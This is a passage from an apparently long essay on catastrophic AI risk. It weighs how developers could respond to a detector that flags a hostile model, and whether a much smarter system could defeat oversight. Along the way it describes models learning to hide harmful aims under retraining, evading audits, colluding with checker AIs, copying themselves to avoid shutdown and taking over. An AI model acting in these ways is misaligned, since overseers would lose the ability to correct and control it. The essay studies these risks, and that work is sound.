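People's conclusions from the alarm would also depend on what they believed beforehand. Someone who had thought that only 1 percent of such systems were hostile would now put the chance for this one at about 15 percent, while someone who had thought half of them were would put it at about 95 percent. A second alarm, from a detector with the same error rates, would raise the first person's estimate to about 77 percent if the two tools' errors were independent. It would add much less if the same harmless quirk could set off both.

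Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to exploit such doubts. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that researchers can sometimes induce current AIs to try to kill their operators in controlled experiments. Nobody can tell how much of this behavior is strategic and how much is the model imitating how an AI is supposed to act, so engineers can dismiss each case as probably not real. They might be right most of the time, but that isn't good enough when a single failure is lethal.

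Their example is OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. Sensors measured the strain on the hull, and the company cited them when people said the hull would fail. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After a few more successful deep dives, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

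Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warning signs are of little use to people who have no theory of what they mean. But OceanGate could have saved those passengers with a rule that any permanent change in the strain would end the dives, even without a full theory of carbon fibre. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule before its detector raised an alarm. The rule would have a serious drawback, because with the error rates above the developer would discard about one harmless system for every hostile one.

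### Deleting the system

Deleting a weak hostile system removes the immediate danger, but Yudkowsky objects that a less careful competitor will then build its own. He makes the point more generally in item 5 of MIRI's edition of his list, where he remarks that a sponge is very safe, but that building one does not prevent anyone else from destroying the world six months later. He used destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers use, as a stand-in for the kind of "pivotal" task that would prevent this, though he said he did not actually advocate it. A developer that deletes every hostile system it finds, and is left with only weak ones, has no system that could perform such a task.

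Safety then depends on the least careful developer. If six developers each had a hostile system and an independent 90 percent chance of deleting it, the chance that all six would do so would be about 53 percent.

Developers might not decide independently, however. In Yudkowsky's example, Facebook AI Research carries on as if it had learned nothing from DeepMind's discovery. But DeepMind could publish the evidence, share the detector and let outsiders examine the model. If that persuaded other developers to check their own systems, one detection could prevent several disasters, though none of the developers would yet have a safe system or know how to build one.

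### Studying the system

Researchers could keep the hostile model, switched off or isolated, and try to find out why it wanted to kill people. *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, another page of the book's supplement, compares this problem with a much simpler fault. AI models sometimes "hallucinate", or make up answers and present them confidently. Engineers can see this happening, but they don't understand exactly which mechanisms cause it and can't remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect deception to be harder to remove. They agree that reading an AI's thoughts would help, but think people would still be far from understanding its mind in detail or knowing how to change it.

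They think researchers would mostly need to know about an AI's future: how its thoughts will change as it gets smarter, how new options will affect the balance of its drives, and how it would alter itself if it could. An alarm shows that a model has a harmful aim now, which doesn't answer any of those questions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more hopeful. His 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes his goal of an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for problems, try to fix them, and scan again to see whether the fix was working, as a doctor does when treating a patient. He reports that Anthropic had already practised the diagnosis by having one team plant a fault in a model and other teams look for it. Several of those teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

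Amodei also describes a tool that can both read a model and change it. Once researchers have found the pattern inside a model that corresponds to a concept, they can strengthen or weaken it. Anthropic strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because it lets researchers change what they find. But making a model keep mentioning a bridge is a much cruder change than giving it good aims that last as it becomes more capable.

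According to Amodei, detection would also help people agree about the danger. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful, power-hungry thoughts in truly real-world conditions. That left people with theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions. The figures above suggest that a single alarm would only partly persuade the sceptics, and that several independent alarms might fully persuade them.

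The main difficulty is that, by his own estimates, the fully developed scan could come years after the systems that most need it. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AIs within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's nearer goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

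Amodei proposed that the United States restrict exports of AI chips to China, build up a lead of one or two years, and use part of it to make interpretability work. That would give a careful American developer time to delete a hostile system and start again without losing to a Chinese developer. It would do nothing about a less careful American competitor.

### Retraining the system

Retraining is the most tempting response because it lets the developer keep an expensive model. The danger, described in item 27, is that training against the detector rewards a model for hiding harmful thoughts as well as for not having them. Neither triggers the detector, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to reach.

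Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI penalised for setting off alarms would learn to hide its intentions far more easily than it would lose them. If its preferences differ from its operators', it would get more of what it wants by subverting them. Developers put enormous effort into training AIs to notice every other kind of useful opportunity, so they would have to preserve that general skill while blocking one of its correct conclusions. Giving the AI different preferences would remove its reason to subvert them, but that is the alignment problem, and penalising alarms doesn't solve it.

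Suppose that retraining fixes the aims of 30 percent of hostile systems, teaches 60 percent to hide their aims, and leaves 10 percent still setting off the alarm. Out of 100 hostile systems, 90 would no longer set off the alarm, but 60 of those would still be hostile. If a model stops setting off the alarm after retraining, the chance that it is still hostile is therefore two in three. Retraining the remaining ten in the same way would not improve those odds, since three would become safe and six would learn to hide their aims.

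Before any retraining, the lack of a flag from the detector was excellent evidence that a system was not hostile. With the error rates in the earlier example, only about one in 180 unflagged systems was hostile. Training against the detector makes the lack of a flag weaker evidence, and the developer may not realise this.

These percentages are invented, and the argument depends on them. If retraining repaired 80 percent of hostile systems and taught only 10 percent to hide their hostility, about 89 percent of the systems the tool no longer flagged would be safe. The results may also depend on the data used for retraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for instance, retraining a deliberately misaligned model on data from the domain that had caused the misalignment seemed to reverse it more effectively, while data from other domains mainly suppressed it.

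### Catching the fault and starting again

A developer can also use the detector without training against it. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. The plan is meant for "early AGI", systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important areas.

The developer trains a model and audits it at several points by many different methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers look for the approximate cause in the training data, the training logs and earlier saved versions of the model. They then rewind training to an earlier point, change whatever seems to have caused the fault, and retrain. They repeat this until the signs stop appearing, and keep monitoring the model after release. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can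 why alignment looks so difficult.

In easy cases, developers might fix the problem by discarding some badly labelled data or correcting a faulty reward. Anthropic gives the example of Claude 3.7, whose partly trained versions cheated on coding tasks. Its researchers noticed the cheating and adjusted the training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

Starting afresh can work much better than retraining against the detector. Suppose that each fresh attempt has a 30 percent chance of producing a safe system, and that the audits miss 10 percent of hostile systems and raise no false alarms. Out of 100 attempts, 30 would produce safe systems that pass, 63 would produce hostile systems that the audits catch, and seven would produce hostile systems that pass. About 81 percent of the systems that pass would be safe, compared with a third in the retraining example.

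If instead only one attempt in 100 produces a safe system, about ten hostile systems pass the same audits for every safe one, so a system that passes has only about a 9 percent chance of being safe. The developer would get some warning, because it would need about nine attempts on average to get one that passed, compared with about three in the other case.

Anthropic makes the same point without the numbers. Every round slightly favours systems that can evade the audits, so a developer that succeeds only after many rounds should worry that it has found a system that is good at evading them. The essay suggests that with excellent and varied audits a developer could plausibly run thousands of rounds without much harm, but with only two or three kinds of audit even a handful could be too many.

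It recommends about half a dozen audits. If six audits each independently missed 10 percent of hostile systems, only one hostile system in a million would pass them all. If each also had a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about a quarter of harmless systems would set off at least one, so the developer would have many ambiguous alarms to investigate. It is optimistic to assume the audits are independent, because a system that could recognise when it was being tested might pass all six for the same reason.

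This plan is the best answer to item 26 because developers find out that their method produced a system that would have killed people, and they are alive to try another method. Yudkowsky's claim about detection is still correct in a narrow sense, since no audit shows anyone how to make a safe system. But people often improve things they don't fully understand by trying several versions and rejecting the bad ones. Whether that works here depends on how often ordinary methods produce a safe system. If they never do, developers with perfect audits will still only reject one system after another. Anthropic thinks existing methods can probably succeed with early AGI, and Yudkowsky thinks they have almost no chance with anything strong enough to matter.

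The two positions concern different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic concedes that its assumptions will probably start to fail for systems that reason much better than people. Existing methods may no longer align such systems, and the systems may evade audits in ways no human tester would have thought of. Anthropic hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy human-level AIs to speed up safety research. The plan also depends on competitors and regulators leaving developers enough time to start again, perhaps at great expense.

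### Would a near miss make people stop?

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether everyone will "just stop" when the alarm goes off, and they clearly doubt it. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks people quite possibly would. In his review of their book, he estimated the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent, a risk he still called insane. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied and restated the blogger's five steps in words the blogger accepted. The percentage for each step assumes that the earlier steps have not prevented the catastrophe.

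| What might prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People never build AIs that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch the AIs being frightening, shut them down and ban them | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AIs turn out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

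Without the shutdown step, the total would be about 6.5 percent. The step matters much more to someone who doesn't expect alignment to work. If people have already built misaligned AIs that could decide to seize power, the blogger's last two steps give a 32 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent without the shutdown step.

Harms considers the 60 percent wildly overconfident. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He cites the blogger's own remark that five things with an 80 percent chance each will all happen only about a third of the time. Using a third in place of 60 percent would raise the blogger's total from 2.6 to about 4.4 percent. For someone who takes misaligned AIs as given, the risk would rise from 32 to about 54 percent.

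This calculation has the same weakness that Harms himself criticises in the blogger's. Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". The five conditions also depend on one another, since an AI that frightened people badly enough would make it much easier for governments to cooperate.

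Harms's more specific objections are better. The blogger cited Chernobyl as a precedent, because people turned against nuclear power after the accident. Harms replies that the accident did not end nuclear power worldwide, and that countries are still building reactors. He thinks governments are much more likely to respond to a serious AI attack by closing civilian projects and spending heavily on their own, in a race against other countries.

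He also asked what the smallest sufficient warning would be. The blogger suggested that it might be the first time an AI commits a murder or runs a long-standing criminal enterprise. A detector reading, with nobody hurt, is much less dramatic than either, so even that estimate gives limited support to the idea that an early alarm alone would lead to a shutdown.

Harms doesn't think a shutdown would count against the book. Its authors want a worldwide ban, and a ban after a near miss would follow their advice. He says the blogger should count it among the ways humanity might never build superintelligence. A shutdown also wouldn't make the AI safe. He asks how noticing the AI's plan to seize power would solve the problem if more training had already failed to fix it. Noticing the plan might frighten people into stopping, but they would then somehow need to stay stopped until they had a solution.

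### What stopping everywhere would require

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China to enforce a pause in AI development. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

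The draft agreement forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is strict, since the agreement's authors estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using company records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

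The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After five years of that, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would take about 240 times as much computation today. The limits would therefore become less effective each year unless research slowed too. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face sanctions, and then stronger measures to disrupt their projects.

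Scher and colleagues accept that all this would have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers of surveillance. The halt might last for decades. They would want it to continue until there is a strong alignment field with years of success and established agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

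An early alarm might help create that will, but China and the United States would each need a reason to believe an alarm from the other's companies. Each side would probably want to run the detector itself, both on its own models and on the one that caused the alarm. That would be awkward for companies that keep their models secret, though less intrusive than the inspections the agreement already requires.

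Waiting until a tool detects a dangerous system would also make the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that countries must stop before anyone has trained such a system, because afterwards controlling training would not be enough. Governments would also have to control who runs the finished model, which would take much more invasive monitoring. If that model could do AI research, it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to begin transparency and confidence-building measures now, and to have the full agreement ready before they need it.

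## Could a much smarter system defeat every countermeasure?

If people wait until a dangerous system exists, they will have to rely on countermeasures that it might resist. Yudkowsky thinks a much smarter system could resist all of them. Arguments about this often run three claims together:

- Overseers cannot predict what the system will do.
- The system can predict what its overseers will do.
- The system wins whatever its overseers do.

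A countermeasure can work even if the overseers can't predict what the system will do and the system can predict what they will do. People can swat a wasp even though nobody can predict its flight path, and a prisoner who knows exactly when the guard will lock the cell may still be unable to get out.

### Being unpredictable is not the same as winning

Yudkowsky's article *Vingean uncertainty* is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

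The article's main example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could always predict its next move could play just as well by making that move themselves. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built it to play better than they did. But they still knew that it would try to win, and the better it played, the surer they could be that it would win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less confidence about the moves and more confidence about the result.

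An observer can be confident about the result because they know how skilful Deep Blue is. Yudkowsky shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that the observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. If the observer thinks Deep Blue is equally likely to make any of 20 legal moves, RandomBlue makes each of them 5 percent of the time. The two players are equally hard to predict on any one turn, but Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found an advantage, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

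Overseers who can't predict a model learn little from that about whether they could stop it, unless they also have evidence that its surprising moves tend to be effective. *Cognitive uncontainability*, from Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, notes that an AI can surprise people while being less competent than they are, because it searches among options that they find hard to explore. Most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior fit this description.

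### Why Yudkowsky expects the smarter system to win

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that a smarter planner considers options its opponents never think of. In item 30 of MIRI's edition of his list, he adds that a plan that could stop everyone else from building a lethal AI would have to use facts people don't know, since otherwise they could already carry it out. They therefore couldn't work out all its effects before approving it. They could fully check an AI's plans only if it were much weaker than they are in that domain.

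Another reason is that a smarter system could foresee the countermeasures. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) briefly replies to people who would just turn a misbehaving AI off: if a person can think of doing that, an AI smarter than any person can too, and will prepare for it. This is a good reason not to rely on surprising the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI's preparations would succeed.

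Overseers can also make some of their decisions at random. Suppose they inspect a random tenth of a system's actions and always recognise a hostile one. A system that needs 20 hostile actions to carry out its plan has only a 12 percent chance of avoiding every inspection, even if it knows the policy perfectly. But if it needs only one hostile action, its chance is 90 percent. It would also do better if it could tamper with the random selection, or if the inspectors couldn't recognise hostile actions.

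Yudkowsky's remaining reason is that a smarter system can exploit regularities its opponents don't know about, as an air conditioner would have done in the thirteenth century. Arbital calls an agent "strongly uncontainable" if it can win with strategies that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Cooling a house with river water would not qualify, because medieval people could have seen why it would work.

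How much this matters depends on the setting. Yudkowsky calls a setting a *rich domain* if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, but a real game of chess is, because a player could also bribe the referee, drug the opponent or move the pieces while nobody is looking. Arbital similarly argues that an AI confined to a simple game still runs on physical hardware, which it might find a way to use as a radio.

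Overseers might respond by giving the system as few options as possible, for example by letting it answer only yes or no. But the safest restrictions tend to make a system useless.

The air conditioner example illustrates how knowledge can defeat inspection, but it also shows a limit to what knowledge can do. Someone who took the complete design back to the thirteenth century would have had no electricity to run it.

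### The proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) offer a mathematical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define a superintelligent machine as one that takes the state of the world as input, can act on the world, and can run any program that any computer could run. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

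Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
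2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since no procedure can do that for every T, the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it shows much less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out any single procedure that works for every program, but overseers need an answer only about the programs they intend to run. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Even Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which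 argues that powerful AI is uncontainable, notes that the proof covers only the general case of arbitrary programs.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues has since become a good illustration of the difference. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify one. The 2016 version of their paper noted that about 40 programs with only five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues settled every remaining case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They sorted 181,385,789 five-state programs into those that stop and those that don't, mostly with methods that each handled a large family of programs, though 13 programs needed individual proofs.

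Proof-checking software verified the whole result, so nobody has to trust the people who produced it, some of whom are anonymous. Overseers could check an untrusted AI's mathematical proofs the same way. Such proofs are a partial exception to Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check a smarter system's work, though he is mainly concerned with plans whose effects depend on the real world.

The same research also shows that this kind of success can quickly become harder to achieve as programs grow. Blanchard and colleagues already know of programs with just six states whose behaviour they believe is mathematically hard to settle. A modern AI model is vastly larger, and CSER concedes that the model's consequences may be hard to predict in practice.

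Developers could instead build systems that are easier to verify. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes assembling an AI from operations already proven to be aligned, and guaranteeing that it always stops. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this approach could work for a superintelligence, because existing verification methods apply only to very restricted programs, such as train schedulers. CSER replies that even an AI better than people at all their usual tasks would not need to run arbitrary programs. Any proof of safety would also need a mathematical definition of harm, and nobody has one that covers the real world.

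The definition of "containable" is also strict, because the control strategy must let every harmless program run. Overseers could instead refuse to run any program that they had not proved safe within an hour. They would reject many harmless programs, perhaps including all the useful ones, but the theorem doesn't rule out this policy.

The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies equally to an unintelligent program that can run other programs, and neither a superintelligence nor its overseers could solve the halting problem. The result is about the limits of checking, so it gives no reason to expect the smarter side to win.

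In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends this kind of result to AIs that rewrite themselves. He proves that no general procedure can determine from a system's present safety whether it will still be safe after its next change. He argues that using a second AI as a supervisor would not solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a fully general AI would itself be fully general and need its own supervisor.

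He accepts that overseers could verify one fixed system at one moment. He also discusses requiring a system to supply a proof of safety with each change, which he describes as a necessary sacrifice. The system would have to give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe. A developer racing against competitors might not accept that loss, but the requirement would still be possible.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

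Some things are unpredictable no matter how intelligent the predictor is. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so no intelligence can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces.

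The arithmetic also shows that a big advantage can be worth little. An error that grows fivefold with each bounce is about 244 million times larger after twelve bounces. An observer whose measurements were a thousand times less precise could still predict seven or eight bounces, so a thousandfold advantage in precision adds only about four.

Chaos of this kind would make it hard for any system to plan every step of a long conflict in advance. But a pinball player doesn't need to predict 12 bounces, because the player can use the flippers to respond to each one. A system that could observe and react faster than its overseers might do the same, or choose a plan that worked however the details turned out.

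A system might also need experiments to learn things it couldn't work out by thinking. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that even a superintelligence might find it hard to develop radically new technology quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would use simulations, extract much more from existing data than people do, and leave enough margin for what it didn't know. They say it would use its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed up development a great deal, but he doubts that it would make the hardest inventions easy, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

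The first dangerous system may be only moderately smarter than humans. Its need to run experiments would give overseers time and a chance to notice what it was doing. That would help much less if the system could win using existing technology.

### Electricity, chips and the off switch

AIs run on hardware that people build and power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an argument based on this, called "checkpoints for intervention". According to this argument, a superintelligence could not destroy humanity until people had built it, given up control of the resources it needs, fully automated the economy, given it access to weapons and failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these points.

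Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, made a version of the argument in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he meant mainly misuse by people. Other critics have argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people as people depend on plants for oxygen.

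Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. Such a system could earn money, persuade people and break into computer networks, so it wouldn't need anyone to grant it resources or access. It would expect people to try to shut it down, and could copy itself elsewhere or make itself so essential that switching it off would do serious damage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug, and think the only chance to stop such a system would come before it reached superintelligence.

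These answers rely heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that exceeds people in virtually every domain will be better than they are at persuasion and hacking, but that doesn't establish that it could do without people. It might need to deceive only a few people to stay switched on, but it would need an enormous number of capable machines to replace the workers in mines, power stations and chip factories. The system's dependence on those workers is therefore a stronger safeguard than the off switch.

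That dependence would do more to keep people alive than to keep them in control. A system that needed human workers could still be in charge of them, and it would have a strong reason to help people automate the economy until it no longer needed them.

The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but Swoboda and colleagues warn that people would have to recognise what they were about to build and then agree not to build it. AI models have often gained new abilities unexpectedly, and tools for interpreting models can give plausible but misleading results. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, but no leading AI laboratory joined it.

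Arguments about particular countermeasures are more useful than general appeals to intelligence. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a country's hidden nuclear missiles or shoot them all down, but the political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about this might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That comparison assumes an equally large gap in intelligence, whereas someone with the right expertise could check whether Fearon's countermeasures would work.

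### Other AIs on the human side

Other AIs could help people stop a superintelligence. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast AI models could continuously review a stronger system's memories, messages and outputs. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could also be billions of other highly competent AIs with reasons to stop any one system from taking over.

Yudkowsky thinks such AIs would also make deals with one another when checking each other's work. In item 35 of the list, he imagines an AI that secretly wants staples and has to submit its designs to another that secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approved a dangerous design. This would work only if the checker could verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky says a human-level intelligence could not do.

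A checker of roughly human ability couldn't make that kind of deal, but a much smarter designer might fool it. A checker smart enough to understand the design might also be smart enough to collude. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. A single honest checker could expose a plot if it understood what it saw, but checkers with similar training might all share the same flaw.

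### Would the winner spare the losers?

A system could defeat every countermeasure without killing everyone. Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted in November 2025) models a misaligned superintelligence that doesn't value human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. Thompson then gradually worsens the people's position in the model.

| People's position | What the superintelligence does |
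|---|---|
| They can credibly punish theft | It buys the zinc |
| They cannot punish it, but can move to a rival superintelligence | It takes a little, if it is patient, so that they stay |
| They cannot punish it or leave | It taxes them, if it is patient, so that they keep producing |
| It has only one opportunity to take from them | They refuse to produce a surplus, and it pays in advance or ignores them |

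In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the system, can't leave, and face a system that cares little about the future. The case where they are trapped shows how this works. Let *S* be what the system gains by taking everything once, *T* what it gains each period by taxing, and *s* what it gains each period after it has taken everything. Its patience is *δ*, the present value to it of one unit received a period later. It prefers taxing if

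*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. Taxing is then better for the system if *δ* is at least about 0.74. If *δ* is 0.9, taxing forever is worth 300 to the system, while taking everything is worth 145. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could make backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against building short-sighted AIs, which some researchers have proposed because such systems might have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown.

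The crucial assumption is that people remain worth keeping. Thompson defends it with comparative advantage. Even if the system could produce zinc better than people can, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power. But people also take up land, energy and materials. Farmers stopped keeping workhorses once tractors could do the work more cheaply, and the system might likewise replace people with machines. If its machines could use those resources to produce 40 per period, *s* would be 40 instead of 5. With *δ* at 0.9, taking everything would then be worth 460, and its advantage would grow if the system were more patient.

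According to the model, a stronger party may have selfish reasons to spare a weaker one, at least while it needs the weaker one's work. But Thompson accepts that the system might enslave people, and expects only that it would leave them enough to stay productive.

### Can anyone build such a system?

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport rejects the whole scenario. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), published on 10 September, responds to Anthropic employees who had said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport writes that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. He thinks that a superintelligence, if possible, is many key innovations away, and that making language models larger "won't be nearly enough".

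AI companies answer that their models will help find those innovations by designing better models. Newport calls this a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. He expects reckless experiments to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and cites the AI agents that hacked other companies in the summer of 2026.

Newport is right that nobody has demonstrated a method for building a superintelligence. But the age of an idea is not evidence against it, and his essay gives no technical reason why AIs could not make the missing discoveries. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in developing AI, and the mathematical results that worried Christiano are discoveries of a kind. This doesn't show that AIs will become superintelligent, but it makes it harder to dismiss the idea that they could contribute major innovations.

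If Newport is right, overseers will never face an opponent of the kind Yudkowsky describes, but Newport doesn't argue that they would defeat one if they did.

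## The record of plans that had to work the first time

The makers of a superintelligence would have to rely on what they learned from weaker systems. People in other fields have sometimes also been unable to test a plan fully before everything depended on it. Yudkowsky draws on such cases in his book with Soares and in *Irretrievability*. His main examples are two spacecraft, a nuclear reactor and the defence of France in 1940.

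Yudkowsky argues that serious, well-informed people failed at these projects, and that AI developers know far less about what they are building than those people knew about theirs. The records of the failures only partly support his argument, because in several cases somebody already knew about the fault or could have found it fairly easily.

### Viking 1

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. Its engineers had asked for at least 90 days of data, and it was still sending pictures and weather reports six years later. They had built it to accept new software by radio because nobody could go to Mars to repair it. Yudkowsky chose this example because a software update left the lander unable to receive further updates.

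By 1982 the lander's batteries were wearing out. Experts reviewed the problem and recommended a new way of charging the batteries, according to *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983). Engineers sent the new instructions that November. Mudgway gives the date as the 19th, but NASA dates the faulty command to the 11th. The instructions went into the part of the computer's memory that held the data for pointing the main antenna at Earth, and the lander never replied.

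The lander had two backups, but both depended on its main antenna. One of its two radio receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna. Ten months earlier, engineers had also programmed the lander to start transmitting by itself if it received nothing from Earth for about eight weeks, but it had no other antenna that could transmit to Earth.

The team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) first suspected a battery switch and took about a week to discover the real mistake. NASA had retired the computers that sent commands automatically, so staff entered them by hand, no more than 24 at a time. Three early rescue attempts were useless because somebody had left out a required sequence. The team later automated the work and sent 312 commands in one session, without success. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers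 probably could not restore contact.

The mistake was irretrievable, but this is a poor example of a first try because the lander had been accepting commands for years. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, the error came from Earth, and more careful checking could have caught it before the update was sent. The closest parallel in AI is a plan to fix a model's faults by retraining it, which works only while the model still lets people retrain it.

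### Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The spacecraft had to pressurise its fuel tanks before firing its main engines. Controllers switched off its transmitter during this step in case the shock of opening the valves damaged it. They expected 14 minutes of silence but never regained contact.

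The investigators therefore had no wreckage and no data from the failure. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how they considered about 60 possible causes and eliminated most of them. They thought the most probable cause was that oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, had slowly leaked through valves and condensed in cold pipes. While the tanks were being pressurised, it could have met the fuel and burst a pipe. The board could not prove this, and it kept three other possible causes on its list. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* reports that the laboratory's own investigators reached the same general conclusions. Contact ended almost three days before the engine was due to fire, although Yudkowsky writes in his essay that the explosion happened when the engine restarted.

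*Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), a news item from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that managers originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Seven months before launch, they postponed this until the spacecraft reached Mars, because other spacecraft had had problems after pressurising early. The valves therefore had to hold for eleven months, in much colder conditions, instead of five days near Earth.

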